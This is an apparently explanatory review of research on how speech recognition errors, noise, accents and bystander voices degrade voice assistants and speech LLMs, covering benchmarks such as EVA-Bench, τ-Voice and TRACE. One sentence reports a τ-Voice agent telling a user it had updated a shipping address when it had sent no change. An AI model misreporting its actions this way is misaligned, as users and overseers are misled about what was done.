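An early Amazon study of both methods, *Are Neural Open-Domain Dialog Systems Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2020), tested TransferTransfo, a chatbot built on the first GPT model, which could either write a reply or select one. The researchers trained it on Topical-Chat, a collection of written conversations between pairs of paid workers. In the selection test, the model had to pick the real next reply from five candidates. The other four were random replies from other conversations, so guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

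The team used a simulator to add recognition errors to the user's turns at a chosen WER. To get real errors, they had people of various ethnicities read 80 of the conversations aloud on their own equipment, and one of Amazon's recognizers transcribed them with a WER between 10 and 39 percent. The table shows the percentage of times the model selected the real reply in the simulated tests, for topics that were common or rare in the training data.

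| User's turn | Common topics | Rare topics |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Without punctuation | 69.7 | 74.8 |
| Simulated errors, 10% WER | 66.6 | 71.5 |
| Simulated errors, 20% WER | 63.8 | 68.4 |
| Simulated errors, 30% WER | 60.0 | 64.5 |

Removing the punctuation lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, even though every word was still correct. With the real recognizer, accuracy fell from 76.3 to 65.6 percent on common topics and from 78.6 to 69.4 percent on rare ones.

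The effect on generated replies is harder to judge. With recognition errors, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the real next reply, rose from 17.4 to 19.0 on common topics and from 24.1 to 25.8 on rare ones. The overlap in words between the model's reply and the real one fell from 15.5 to 14.5 percent on common topics and from 16.1 to 15.4 percent on rare ones. These changes look small, but there are many good ways to answer a remark, so word overlap was low even with perfect text and cannot show much damage.

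The averages don't show how a particular recognition error affects a reply. In one example, a user said that something had cost $110 million, but the transcript included "hungry and 10 medium". The model trained on written text generated a reply about whether "she can eat the food".

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues then trained the model on text with simulated errors. This produced a better reply about money in that example, but the overall gain was marginal. With real recognition errors, selection accuracy on common topics rose from 65.6 percent to between 65.7 and 67.2 percent, depending on the simulated WER, and on rare topics from 69.4 to about 71 percent. A model trained on correct words without punctuation did about as well, at 66.4 percent on common topics and 71.3 percent on rare ones. Most of the gain may therefore have come from adapting to missing punctuation rather than to wrong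 words. The simulator was also unrealistic, since only about 10 percent of the real word substitutions appeared among the simulated ones.

Human judges rated the generated replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The model trained on written text averaged 3.2 on common topics and 3.6 on rare ones, while the best of the retrained models averaged 3.4 and 3.7. The margins of error were about ±0.25, so the judges may not have perceived any real improvement. They rated only replies to faulty transcripts, so the scores do not show how much harm the errors did.

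The model received only the user's latest turn during testing, although the paper's title refers to errors "in the dialog history", so the results don't show how errors build up over a conversation. They are also of mainly historical interest, because the chatbot was tiny by current standards. But a benchmark from the following year, *How Robust r u?* (2021), supports the finding on selection. Recognition errors did more damage to a system's ability to notice that a user needed outside information and select the right piece than to its ability to track the details of a request.

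### Korean questions and four language models

In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) tested whether a much larger language model can guess what the user meant despite recognition errors. They used 1,500 written questions, each about a short passage. A speech synthesizer read the questions in one Korean voice, and the researchers added noise at seven levels. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the audio, and four language models each received the transcript with the original text of the passage.

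The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which here measure how much the answers overlap with the correct answer. The first row gives the recognizer's character error rate, which suits Korean better than WER because word boundaries are less clear.

| | Correct text | Clean speech | 5 dB | 0 dB | −10 dB | Kept at −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters wrong | – | 3.2% | 6.9% | 11.4% | 49.8% | – |
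| SOLAR-10.7B | 66.3 | 65.2 | 63.6 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 76.1 | 51.8 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9 | 84.1 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 58.0 | 68% |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 87.0 | 86.3 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 67% |

The models' scores on correct text differ by about 20 points, but at 0 dB each model keeps 93 or 94 percent of its score. Jung and Choi conclude that the main problem is information lost during recognition, which a stronger language model cannot restore. The results down to 0 dB fit this conclusion well. At −10 dB, the models keep between 63 and 71 percent, and the larger Qwen model keeps more than the smaller one, so a stronger model may recover a little from very poor transcripts.

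The passage probably made the task easier than answering a question asked of a smart speaker. It limits the possible answers, and a model can sometimes find the right one from a few correctly transcribed words. An assistant without a passage has only the mistranscribed question to work from.

Mild errors did little damage on average, but some ruined the reply. In one example, Whisper got a single character wrong and turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the "first dynasty". Many Korean words of Chinese origin contain one-syllable units of meaning, and each syllable is written as one character, so one wrong character can replace a whole unit of meaning.

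Jung and Choi found 1,206 cases in which the transcript differed from the reference by one character. In these cases, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer 53.4 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 percent for all the questions with correct text. The gap suggests serious damage, but the two figures cover different sets of questions. The comparison doesn't include the model's accuracy on the same questions with correct text, which might also have been below average.

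They also sorted the cases by type of error. Accuracy was 53.2 percent when the wrong character was in a content word and 55.3 percent when it was in a particle, a short ending that marks a word's role in the sentence. With only 150 particle errors, the 55.3 percent figure has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Warning the language model about possible recognition errors did not help. Jung and Choi added a note that the question came from a speech recognizer, might contain errors and should be read for its original intent. Average F1 across the noisy conditions changed by less than 1 point for three of the models and fell by 3.7 points for SOLAR.

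### Matched-backbone testing

In principle, a speech LLM can avoid the loss by working from the audio. Jung and Choi compared the cascade that used Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a speech LLM built on the same language model. The speech LLM's F1 was 85.0 on clean speech and 63.0 at −10 dB, compared with 81.3 and 51.8 for the cascade.

Better speech recognition does not explain all of this lead. The cascade's language model scored only 81.9 when given the correct text, so even with a perfect recognizer the cascade would have been 3 points behind the speech LLM on clean speech. Qwen2.5-Omni's developers had trained it further, which may have made it better at answering questions in general. Testing the speech LLM on the same questions as text would have shown how much better.

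*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison called matched-backbone testing. The backbone is the language model inside a speech LLM. The tester builds a cascade from a speech recognizer and the same language model, then gives both systems the same recordings and compares their answers one by one. If the transcript contains everything the task requires, the hypothesis predicts that the two systems will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

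To measure agreement, Billa used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two systems give the same answer after allowing for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the systems always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If both systems use each of four answers equally often, they would agree on 25 percent of the items by chance, so a kappa of 0.93 means they agree on about 95 percent.

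Ultravox, a speech LLM built on Llama-3.1-8B, reached that figure when it was compared with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and the same Llama model on sorting news items into four topics. Kappa was 0.78 on multiple-choice questions that require common sense and 0.75 on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. On the common-sense questions, it was only 0.65 when Billa compared Ultravox with a cascade that used a different language model. A tester who made only that comparison would have wrongly attributed some of the effect of using different language models to the way Ultravox handles audio.

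When Ultravox and its matched cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In 81 percent of these joint errors, the transcription was correct. For example, both systems labeled a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft as business, while the data set labeled it science and technology, an error that better speech recognition could not have prevented.

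Faulty transcripts caused some of the joint errors. One common-sense question asked where a "mountie", a Canadian police officer, would be if he were at a subway station. The transcript had "Amante" instead, which removed the only clue to Canada, and both systems answered New York City instead of Toronto. For the film reviews, 66 percent of the joint errors followed a faulty transcript. Losing a single "not" can reverse a review's meaning, whereas a news story usually contains several words that point to its topic. The faulty transcripts did not necessarily cause these review errors, since the language model might have misjudged the same reviews from perfect text.

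Unlike some other speech LLMs, Qwen2-Audio did not behave like a cascade. Its agreement with its matched cascade on the reviews had a kappa of only 0.54. It was also less accurate than the strongest cascade, judging 82.2 percent of the reviews correctly compared with 88.5 percent.

Billa also looked for a transcript inside Ultravox. He decoded the words closest to the model's internal state at its last layer and gave them to a separate copy of Llama. Only 34 percent of the decoded tokens (words or pieces of words) occurred in the reference transcript. The copy still agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics, with a kappa of 0.94, but on film reviews kappa was 0.14. Two systems can therefore agree on news topics even when one of them works from a poor transcript, so high agreement on this task does not mean that a speech LLM and a cascade would write the same reply to a user.

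In another experiment, Billa removed the part of the model's internal state that best predicted the text. Accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9 percent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size left it at 78.9 percent. Billa takes this as evidence that the model needs an internal transcript to answer. But guessing among four topics would give about 25 percent, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers. He removed that part both while the model was processing speech and while it was writing, which may have damaged its ability to write.

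Background voices hurt the speech LLMs more than the strongest cascade. When these voices were as loud as the speaker, the cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points across the tasks, while the speech LLMs lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on the reviews and the common-sense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2 points higher than the cascade on clean reviews but 5.6 points lower on reviews with the background voices. The comparison was not matched, because the cascade used Qwen2.5-7B, which none of the speech LLMs contained. Jung and Choi found the opposite in Korean, as did Choi and colleagues in their tests of intents and slots.

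Billa's results are also limited because all the speech for these tasks was synthesized, and synthesized speech rarely contains hesitations or slurred words. The speech LLMs are older than those in current products, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is several versions behind. The method will still be useful when the figures are out of date, but only for models whose language model is available separately. Outsiders cannot build a matched cascade for a closed model such as Gemini.

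Cascades also remain common in commercial products. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Proactive for Uncertainty* that they are the mainstream design for real-world spoken dialogue systems, partly because engineers can inspect the recognizer's output.

### Errors that stay in the conversation

A low error rate per turn can still affect many conversations. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025) reports on an Alexa service that helped people with cooking and home repairs. Only 4.1 percent of user turns had a recognition error, but 18.2 percent of conversations had at least one. If errors were independent, that rate per turn would produce about the same share in five-turn conversations. Just over half of the errors occurred during the opening search, when users had to name what they wanted to cook or repair, and an error there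 can affect every later step.

A wrong word in the conversation history can also make later recognition less accurate, because some recognizers now use earlier turns as clues to the current one. *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 250 Mandarin names and terms in synthetic speech. For each one, the current request stayed the same and only the preceding exchange changed. The table shows the percentage of cases in which two speech LLMs, used as recognizers, got the name or term right.

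| Previous exchange, as text | Qwen3-Omni | Step-Audio-2-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 67.2 |
| On an unrelated topic | 68.4 | 63.2 |
| Name right in the transcript and the reply | 95.6 | 93.2 |
| Name wrong in the transcript, right in the reply | 96.0 | 90.0 |
| Name wrong in both | 67.6 | 52.8 |

Both recognizers did worse when the assistant's reply repeated the wrong name than when they had no conversation history. Qwen3-Omni did almost as badly after an unrelated exchange, with a difference of only two names out of 250. For Step-Audio-2-mini, the wrong name was clearly more harmful than an unrelated exchange, lowering its score by another 10 points. The earlier error did little or no harm if the reply used the right name. The assistant's reply after a recognition error can therefore matter more than the error itself.

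When both the old transcript and the assistant's reply had the name wrong, replacing the transcript with the original audio raised accuracy to 72.0 percent for Qwen3-Omni and 59.2 percent for Step-Audio-2-mini. Both results were still below those with no history, perhaps because the wrong name remained in the reply. Li and colleagues tested only one previous exchange, so a longer history could have a larger or smaller effect.

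The language model that writes the reply may have a similar weakness. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews research on text conversations and concludes that language models may rely too heavily on earlier turns, including wrong ones.

Speech LLMs can keep earlier turns as audio, which avoids fixing a wrong word in the history, but some of them make poor use of that audio. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tested six models on 354 conversations in ten languages. To succeed, a model's last reply had to meet every criterion for that conversation, such as remembering an earlier fact or following a correction. The researchers replaced the earlier user turns, the latest one or both with transcripts that the same model had made. They also tested each model with reference transcripts. These are the average success rates for three of the models,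 in percent:

| User's turns | Muse-Spark 1.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as reference transcripts | 64.0 | 63.0 | 60.9 |
| All as audio | 32.4 | 54.4 | 60.2 |
| Earlier turns as the model's transcripts | 52.5 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Latest turn as the model's transcript | 38.6 | 57.1 | 60.1 |
| All as the model's transcripts | 58.6 | 60.8 | 58.8 |

Muse-Spark was the best of the six models with reference transcripts and the worst with audio. When given its own transcripts, it recovered 26 of the 32 points it had lost. It could evidently transcribe most of the important words when asked, so ordinary misrecognition explains only a small part of the loss. Either it recognized the words less well while composing a reply, or it recognized them and failed to use them.

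Replacing the earlier turns helped Muse-Spark and Gemini more than replacing the latest one. However, the conversations had about five user turns on average, so replacing the earlier turns usually meant replacing around four recordings instead of one. The result therefore does not show that older audio is harder to use than the same amount of recent audio. Speech in nine of the ten languages was also synthetic, and the assistant's earlier replies were fixed text, so a model's mistakes in one reply did not carry over into later turns.

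Qwen3.8 Omni did not benefit from transcripts on average. With audio, it failed about 12 percent of the memory criteria that it had met with reference transcripts, but it gained nearly as many successes on other criteria, so its overall loss was small.

### Rerunning a failed case with the right words

A tester should rerun each failed case with the reference transcript before attributing the failure to the recognizer, because the language model might have failed anyway. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations with several speakers, two versions of Gemini gained at most 10.4 points from clean, labelled transcripts and still failed 10 to 22 percent of the cases because of reasoning errors. The smaller Gemma 4-12B gained more than 40 points, so better handling of audio would help it a great deal.

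*τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents that carry out tasks, includes an analysis of 48 failures on noise-sensitive tasks. Transcription errors accounted for 16 of them, and logic errors for just as many.

Rerunning failed requests with reference transcripts requires a control because a language model's replies can vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model fails one request in five at random, whatever the transcript. Out of 1,000 requests, 200 fail. When the tester reruns those 200 with reference transcripts, 160 succeed, but 160 would also have succeeded with the original transcripts. Without that comparison, the tester would wrongly attribute 80 percent of the failures to recognition. The tester should rerun the failed cases with both transcripts and attribute to recognition only the difference between the two failure rates.

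For a speech LLM, a third version of the input helps to separate misheard words from poor use of the audio. The tester asks the model to transcribe the recording, then gives it that transcript as text. If each result holds up over repeated runs, the likely cause is as follows:

| Audio | Model's own transcript | Reference transcript | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Works | The model misheard the words |
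| Fails | Works | Works | The model can transcribe the words but doesn't use them well from audio |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The language model fails even with the right words |

In a conversation of several turns, the tester has to correct the earlier user turns as well as the latest one. The assistant's earlier replies may repeat the misheard word, so they need correcting too. In the cooking example, correcting "beef" to "beets" in the user's first question would leave a reply about beef in the history. The tester should regenerate that reply from the corrected question, then continue the conversation from there.

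## Testing a whole assistant on clean and degraded speech

Word error rate, intent accuracy and scores for single replies each measure one part of an assistant's work. Whether a user's delivery goes to the right address depends on what the assistant does over the whole conversation. It may mishear the street number, ask the user to repeat it and then place the right order. It may also recognize every word and still fail. *τ-Voice* describes a conversation in which the agent told the user "I've updated your shipping address" but had not sent the change to any system.

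Noise can make an assistant misjudge who is speaking or when the user has finished, as well as which words were said. Ivry and colleagues point out that a bystander's "fifty" can replace the user's "fifteen" even if the assistant recognizes both numbers correctly. If the user says "fifty, sorry, fifteen" and noise covers the start of the correction, the assistant may place the order too early, and understanding the correction a second later doesn't undo it.

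A test of the whole assistant therefore scores the result of a task, such as the orders left in a database, and the actions that led to it. The test also needs clean speech for comparison. An assistant that completes 60 percent of its tasks in noise might complete only 62 percent without it, in which case noise causes few of the failures.

### The TRACE workflow

In September 2026 Ivry and colleagues proposed TRACE, a procedure for such tests named after its five steps. They illustrated it with the delivery to 15 Oak Street.

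1. Task: The tester writes down the goal, the forbidden actions and the limits on time and turns before the test begins. Here the goal is exactly one active order for 15 Oak Street. The assistant must not place a wrong order, and it must not order before it has obtained the number from the user.
2. Recording: The tester chooses recordings that represent the product's users and rooms, and marks where the word "fifteen" starts and ends.
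3. Acoustics: The tester degrades a copy of each recording. In the example, silence replaces "fifteen", like a dropout on a bad connection. The tester then checks whether the remaining audio or the context still reveals the number. If neither does, the assistant has to ask. Some changes alter the right answer itself, as when a tester adds a voice to a recording and asks how many people are speaking.
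4. Comparison: The same assistant, with the same settings, handles both versions of each recording, each time in a fresh conversation. The simulated user follows the same rule in both, and either supplies the number when asked or gives up.
5. Effects: The tester scores whether each conversation reached the goal, whether it contained a forbidden action (a violation), whether the assistant recovered from a problem and how many extra turns the user needed.

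Ivry and colleagues invented the counts below, for ten recordings, to show the method. They are not measurements of any assistant.

| What happened | Original audio | Number removed | Goal reached | Violation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order at once | 9 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong order, then cancelled and replaced | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asked, got the number, correct order | 0 | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
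| Asked, but the user gave up | 0 | 2 | No | No | No |
| Guessed the number correctly | 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

Success, which means reaching the goal without a violation, falls from 90 to 60 percent when the number is missing. Violations rise from 10 to 20 percent, and the average number of extra user turns rises from 0.1 to 0.8. A tester who checked only the final orders would report a smaller fall in success, from 100 to 80 percent, and would miss all three violations.

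The wrong order counts as a failure even though the assistant later cancelled it. Cancelling an order works only if someone notices the mistake before the package leaves, and some actions can't be undone, such as sending a recording to a contact, as in Danielle's case. If testers scored only the final state, an assistant that acts first and corrects itself later would get the same mark as one that never made the mistake. The two lucky guesses also count as failures, because an assistant that guesses street numbers will sooner or later guess wrong.

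The other two failures with the number removed happened because the simulated user refused to continue after the assistant correctly asked for the number. If every simulated user had cooperated and the assistant had used their answers, success would have been 80 percent instead of 60. Anyone who publishes a TRACE result should therefore describe how the simulated users behave.

Ten recordings would also be too few for a real test. Suppose that for three of them the assistant succeeds with the original audio and fails with the degraded copy, and the reverse never happens. If the missing number made no difference, all three changes would still go in the same direction 25 percent of the time. With 20 recordings and the same proportions, all six would do so only about 3 percent of the time.

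The example degrades only the first request, so the user's answer to the assistant's question is clean. In a noisy kitchen, that answer would be noisy too. Ivry and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can miss failures, and they had not yet tried TRACE on real assistants.

### EVA-Bench: accents and background noise

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 real systems on clean and degraded speech. Its 213 scenarios cover airline customer service, human resources in healthcare and an IT help desk. In each, a simulated caller with a synthetic voice pursues a fixed goal, such as moving to a flight that leaves before 10 p.m. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, and the task fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra. Simulated callers also make mistakes, so automatic checks looked for callers who had strayed from their goal.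 In a sample of four systems, 12 percent of trials failed these checks and were rerun.

Seven of the systems were cascades, three were speech-to-speech models (speech LLMs that also produce the spoken answer), and two combined a speech LLM with a separate speech synthesizer. To test robustness, the team ran 90 of the scenarios three times each with a French-accented caller, with coffee-shop noise and with both.

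The team compared each system's results on degraded speech with its own results on clean speech, using a paired sign-flip permutation test. For each scenario, they subtracted the clean score from the degraded score. If the accent had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so they flipped the signs at random many times and recalculated the average each time. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. With many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, so the team also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

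The table shows the average change in task completion, in percentage points.

| Condition | Cascades | Speech-to-speech models |
|---|---|---|
| French accent | −10 | No significant loss in any model |
| Coffee-shop noise | −10 | −4 |
| Both | −19 | Within 5 points of clean speech |

The worst cascade lost 17 points with the accented caller. None of the 27 accuracy comparisons for the speech-to-speech models showed a significant loss.

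A small loss could still have gone undetected. If the differences between conditions had a standard deviation of 40 points across the 90 scenarios, the margin of error on one system's average would be about 8 points even before the correction, which could easily hide a real loss of 4 or 5 points. But a loss that small would hardly explain the gap between the two designs when accent and noise were combined.

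The accented caller had a different synthetic voice from the clean one, so the voice itself may have caused some of the loss. The team also tested only one accent and one type of noise.

Cascades varied widely. Depending on the system, between 11 and 87 percent of the combinations of measure and condition showed a significant loss, and the two cascades that held up best behaved more like speech-to-speech models. A buyer therefore can't tell how well a product will handle degraded speech just from knowing that it is a cascade.

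Names, dates and confirmation codes seem to be a weak point. Across the seven cascades, the share of these details that the recognizer got right correlated with task completion at 0.93. Cascades whose recognizers got less than 70 percent of them right completed 37 percent of their tasks, compared with 60 percent for the others. The recognizers may not explain all of this difference, because the language models also differed. Two cascades used the same recognizer, Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 60.9 percent of the clean tasks, and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 46.5 percent. Their speech synthesizers differed too, but the language model is the more likely cause of most of that gap.

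The speech-to-speech models had no general advantage on clean speech. The best one, GPT-Realtime-1.5, completed about 74 percent of the tasks, as did the best cascade. Speech-to-speech models broke the organization's policies more often than cascades did, with the share of conversations containing a violation about 25 percentage points higher on average. Some of this gap may arise because a system that stops early has fewer chances to break a policy.

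### Why one trial is not enough

On clean speech, Bogavelli and colleagues ran every scenario five times and reported three scores:

- pass@1: the share of all trials that pass
- pass@5: the share of scenarios that pass at least once in five trials
- pass^5: the estimated probability of passing five times in a row, averaged over the scenarios

If pᵢ is the share of trials that pass in scenario i, and there are N scenarios,

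pass^5 = (p₁⁵ + p₂⁵ + … + p_N⁵) / N

Suppose one assistant always passes half of the scenarios and always fails the rest, while another has an even chance of passing each scenario on every attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. The first also has a pass^5 of 50 percent, but the second has only 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. A customer who makes the same request every week would find the second much less dependable.

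The real systems were inconsistent across repeated trials. To pass on accuracy, an agent had to complete the task, keep to its policies and the facts it had retrieved, and speak details such as codes correctly. The cascade with GPT-5.4 had a 50 percent chance of passing a single trial (pass@1), an 81 percent chance of passing at least one of five (pass@5), and a 22 percent chance of passing all five (pass^5). Across the 12 systems, the median gap between pass@5 and pass^5 was 44 points. Bogavelli and colleagues concluded that single-trial scores systematically overstate how reliable a system will be in use.

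Their reliability scores are probably too high as well. Each pᵢ is a rough estimate from only five trials, and when it is raised to the fifth power, overestimates raise the score more than underestimates lower it. For a scenario with a true pass rate of 50 percent, the formula gives 11 percent on average instead of 3 percent.

Repeated trials also help separate the effect of noise from chance. In a subset of the systems, variation between trials of the same scenario accounted for 53 to 100 percent of the variation in the automatically calculated scores.

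### τ-Voice and VoiceBench

*τ-Voice* gives reason to doubt that accents are harmless to speech-to-speech models, which the EVA-Bench results might suggest. *τ-Voice* tests agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks and, like EVA-Bench, checks the final database. The agents are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. For the 114 retail tasks, the researchers added each difficulty separately. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

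| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| Background noise and a poor connection | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| Varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| Interruptions, coughs and side remarks | 33 | 57 | 52 |
| All three | 30 | 45 | 39 |

xAI's agent lost 18 points with accented callers, slightly more than the worst cascade in EVA-Bench, while Google's lost 1. The accents came from synthetic voices, and the researchers call these results indicative. Bogavelli and colleagues also object that the callers' personalities changed along with their accents. Even so, bypassing the transcript evidently does not guarantee that an agent understands everyone equally well.

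Across all the tasks, the agents completed 31 to 51 percent in clean conditions and 26 to 38 percent in realistic ones. GPT-5 completed 85 percent when it received the same tasks as text. Much of that gap may come from GPT-5 reasoning before it answers, since GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't, completed 54 percent. In realistic conditions, xAI's agent completed the most tasks, but it interrupted users in 84 percent of turns. *DuplexWorld* (2026) extends this kind of test to six simulated settings and measures whether repeated runs all succeed.

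*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, tests answers to single spoken requests instead of completed tasks. It varies the speaker's age, speed and accent, the surroundings, and the wording, which can include hesitations and corrections such as "the nocebo, I mean, the placebo phenomenon". Mispronounced words lowered scores by an average of 20 percent, while grammatical errors lowered them by 3 percent.

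The best systems in that test were cascades. A simple one with Whisper large-v3 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 79 out of 100 overall, while the open speech LLMs of the time scored between 27 and 56. OpenAI's GPT-4o did almost as well with audio (86) as with Whisper's transcripts (87). The cascade also coped best with noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recognizer filters out much of the noise before the language model receives the transcript.

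### When a bystander's words become the user's

An assistant can misjudge who spoke even when every word in the transcript is right. In an example from *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a user asks "Should we order the new pasta?" and a companion cuts in with "No, let's just get the usual." An assistant that attributes both sentences to the user will conclude that the user has changed their mind.

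The team built about 2,000 synthetic recordings of such interruptions and kept only those that Whisper transcribed without error. They then tested whether five speech LLMs used relevant interruptions, such as a correction, and ignored irrelevant ones while still answering the user. The models did so in only 19 to 24 percent of cases. These figures depend on the team's own view of how an assistant should behave, which the models had no access to. ChatGPT-4o-audio's replies matched that view in 21 percent of cases but still averaged 4.1 out of 5 for helpfulness.

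A second test gives clearer evidence that models make little use of differences between voices. The team synthesized both parts of some exchanges in the user's voice, so only the sound showed whether someone else had interrupted. Kimi-Audio's replies to the one-voice and two-voice versions were nearly identical, with a word-overlap score of 0.99 out of 1. ChatGPT-4o-audio scored 0.93.

Telling Qwen2.5-Omni that several people were in the room raised its rate of suitable responses only from 24 to 37 percent. Training it on interruptions and ordinary requests raised the rate to 82 percent, but the model then treated 67 percent of the single-voice recordings as interruptions. It had learned to recognize the wording of an interruption instead of a change of voice. Adding single-voice counterexamples to the training data cut this error to 16 percent and left the rate of suitable responses nearly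 unchanged at 83 percent. On 100 recordings of real people, training raised the rate from 17 to 60 percent, so part of the gain did not carry over from synthetic speech.

A cascade is no better protected if its transcript doesn't show who spoke. It needs a recognizer that labels speakers, and it needs to be tested on recordings that include other people in the room.

### Why studies disagree about noise

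Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether cascades or speech LLMs handle noise better. The table compares their studies. "Matched" means that the cascade and the speech LLM use the same language model, or nearly the same one.

| Study | Speech and noise | Task | Speech LLMs | Matched? | Better in noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Synthetic; babble and white noise | Open questions | Models from 2024 | Only LLaMA-Omni | Cascade |
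| Billa | Synthetic; babble | Topics, film reviews, common sense | Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox, Phi-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not in the main noise comparison | Cascade |
| Choi and colleagues | Human; babble | Intents, slots, commands | Qwen2.5-Omni | Yes | Speech LLM, except on some slot scores |
| Jung and Choi | Synthetic Korean; noise | Questions about a passage | Qwen2.5-Omni | Yes | Speech LLM |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | Synthetic; coffee shop | Whole service calls | GPT-Realtime, Gemini Live | No | Speech-to-speech |

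Billa and Choi and colleagues both used Whisper large-v3 in the cascade, so the recognizer cannot explain why their results conflict. The kind of noise is also an unlikely cause, since both mixed in background voices from the MUSAN collection, down to 0 decibels. The seven cascades in EVA-Bench used six different recognizers, which may be one reason they varied so much.

The recordings and the tasks differed more. At 0 decibels, Billa's strongest cascade lost at most 4.2 points, while Choi and colleagues' larger cascade lost 56 points on SLURP's intents. Clear synthetic speech is probably easier to recover from noise than the speech of volunteers moving around a room. A wrong word also affects Billa's news topics less than it affects a short command. These differences help explain why Billa's cascade lost so little, but not why the speech LLMs lost more on the same recordings. Synthetic speech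 doesn't always favor cascades, since the speech LLM did better in Jung and Choi's Korean test.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing final scores instead of how far each system's score dropped. On SLURP's intents, Choi and colleagues' larger speech LLM led the cascade by 7 points at 0 decibels, but it already led by 4 on clean speech. On slots, it lost 43 points between clean speech and 0 decibels, while the cascade lost 39. Their private set of smart-home commands gives stronger evidence that the speech LLM handles noise better, since it lost 35 points there and the cascade lost 45.

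Whether a study matched the language models does not explain the pattern either. LLaMA-Omni had the same language model as Chen and colleagues' simple cascade and used Whisper large-v3 to process the audio, yet it scored 38 overall, while the cascade scored 79. When both received text, LLaMA-Omni scored 74 and the cascade 81, so most of the gap came from how LLaMA-Omni's developers connected the audio to the language model. EVA-Bench did not match the language models, and its speech-to-speech systems still lost less.

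The age of the models fits the results best. Cascades were more robust than the older speech LLMs that Chen and colleagues and Billa tested, but less robust than the newer ones in the other three studies. Newer training methods may have made audio input more reliable. But the evidence for this is weaker than three independent studies would provide, because Choi and Jung worked on both of the studies that used Qwen2.5-Omni. Choi and colleagues also trained their models for the tasks, whereas Billa tested his without further training.

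To separate these explanations, a tester could run Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and a matched cascade for each on both Billa's tasks and SLURP, using human and synthetic recordings of the same words. If Qwen2.5-Omni lost less performance than its cascade in every test and Qwen2-Audio lost more, the difference between the models would be the cause. If the result changed with the task or the recordings, a team would have to test both designs on its own users' requests rather than rely on a general ranking.

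## Measuring offensive and harmful replies

Task scores weight all failures equally, whether an assistant sets the wrong timer or says something obscene to a child. A team that wants to know how often its assistant offends or endangers people therefore has to count those failures separately. Recognition errors can cause offensive or harmful replies in four ways, and researchers have measured some of these much better than others.

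| What goes wrong | Example | What researchers seem to have measured |
|---|---|---|
| The recognizer inserts an offensive word, and the assistant repeats or displays it | "crab" becomes "crap" | The rate in transcripts, but not in assistants' replies |
| The assistant matches an innocent request to explicit content | Possibly the toddler's request for "Digger, Digger" | No rate, only single incidents |
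| The assistant misrecognizes a medical question or a plea for help and answers wrongly | A description of chest pain becomes nonsense | The rate of harmful outcomes, but not the share due to recognition errors |
| A safety filter receives the wrong text | The transcript lacks the word that made a request dangerous | Missed harm in synthetic conversations, but not wrongful refusals |

### Offensive words in transcripts of children's videos

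Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, counted the offensive words that two commercial recognizers put into transcripts of children's videos. They collected English-language videos from 24 popular YouTube Kids channels, including Sesame Street and Ryan's World. The paper gives the number of videos as 7,103 in one place and 7,013 in another, and its counts for each channel add up to 7,013. For each video, they took YouTube's automatic captions, which come from Google's recognizer, and ran the audio through Amazon Transcribe.

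They then needed a list of words unsuitable for children, which they built as follows:

1. They combined a public list of more than 1,300 offensive words with 76 taboo words that children aged 1 to 10 had used in a field study.
2. They collected the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films released since 2000 with a G rating, which means suitable for all ages.
3. They removed every word that occurred at least five times in those subtitles, such as "stupid", "dog" and "shoot".
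4. They removed words for nationalities and religions by hand, which left 1,301 words.

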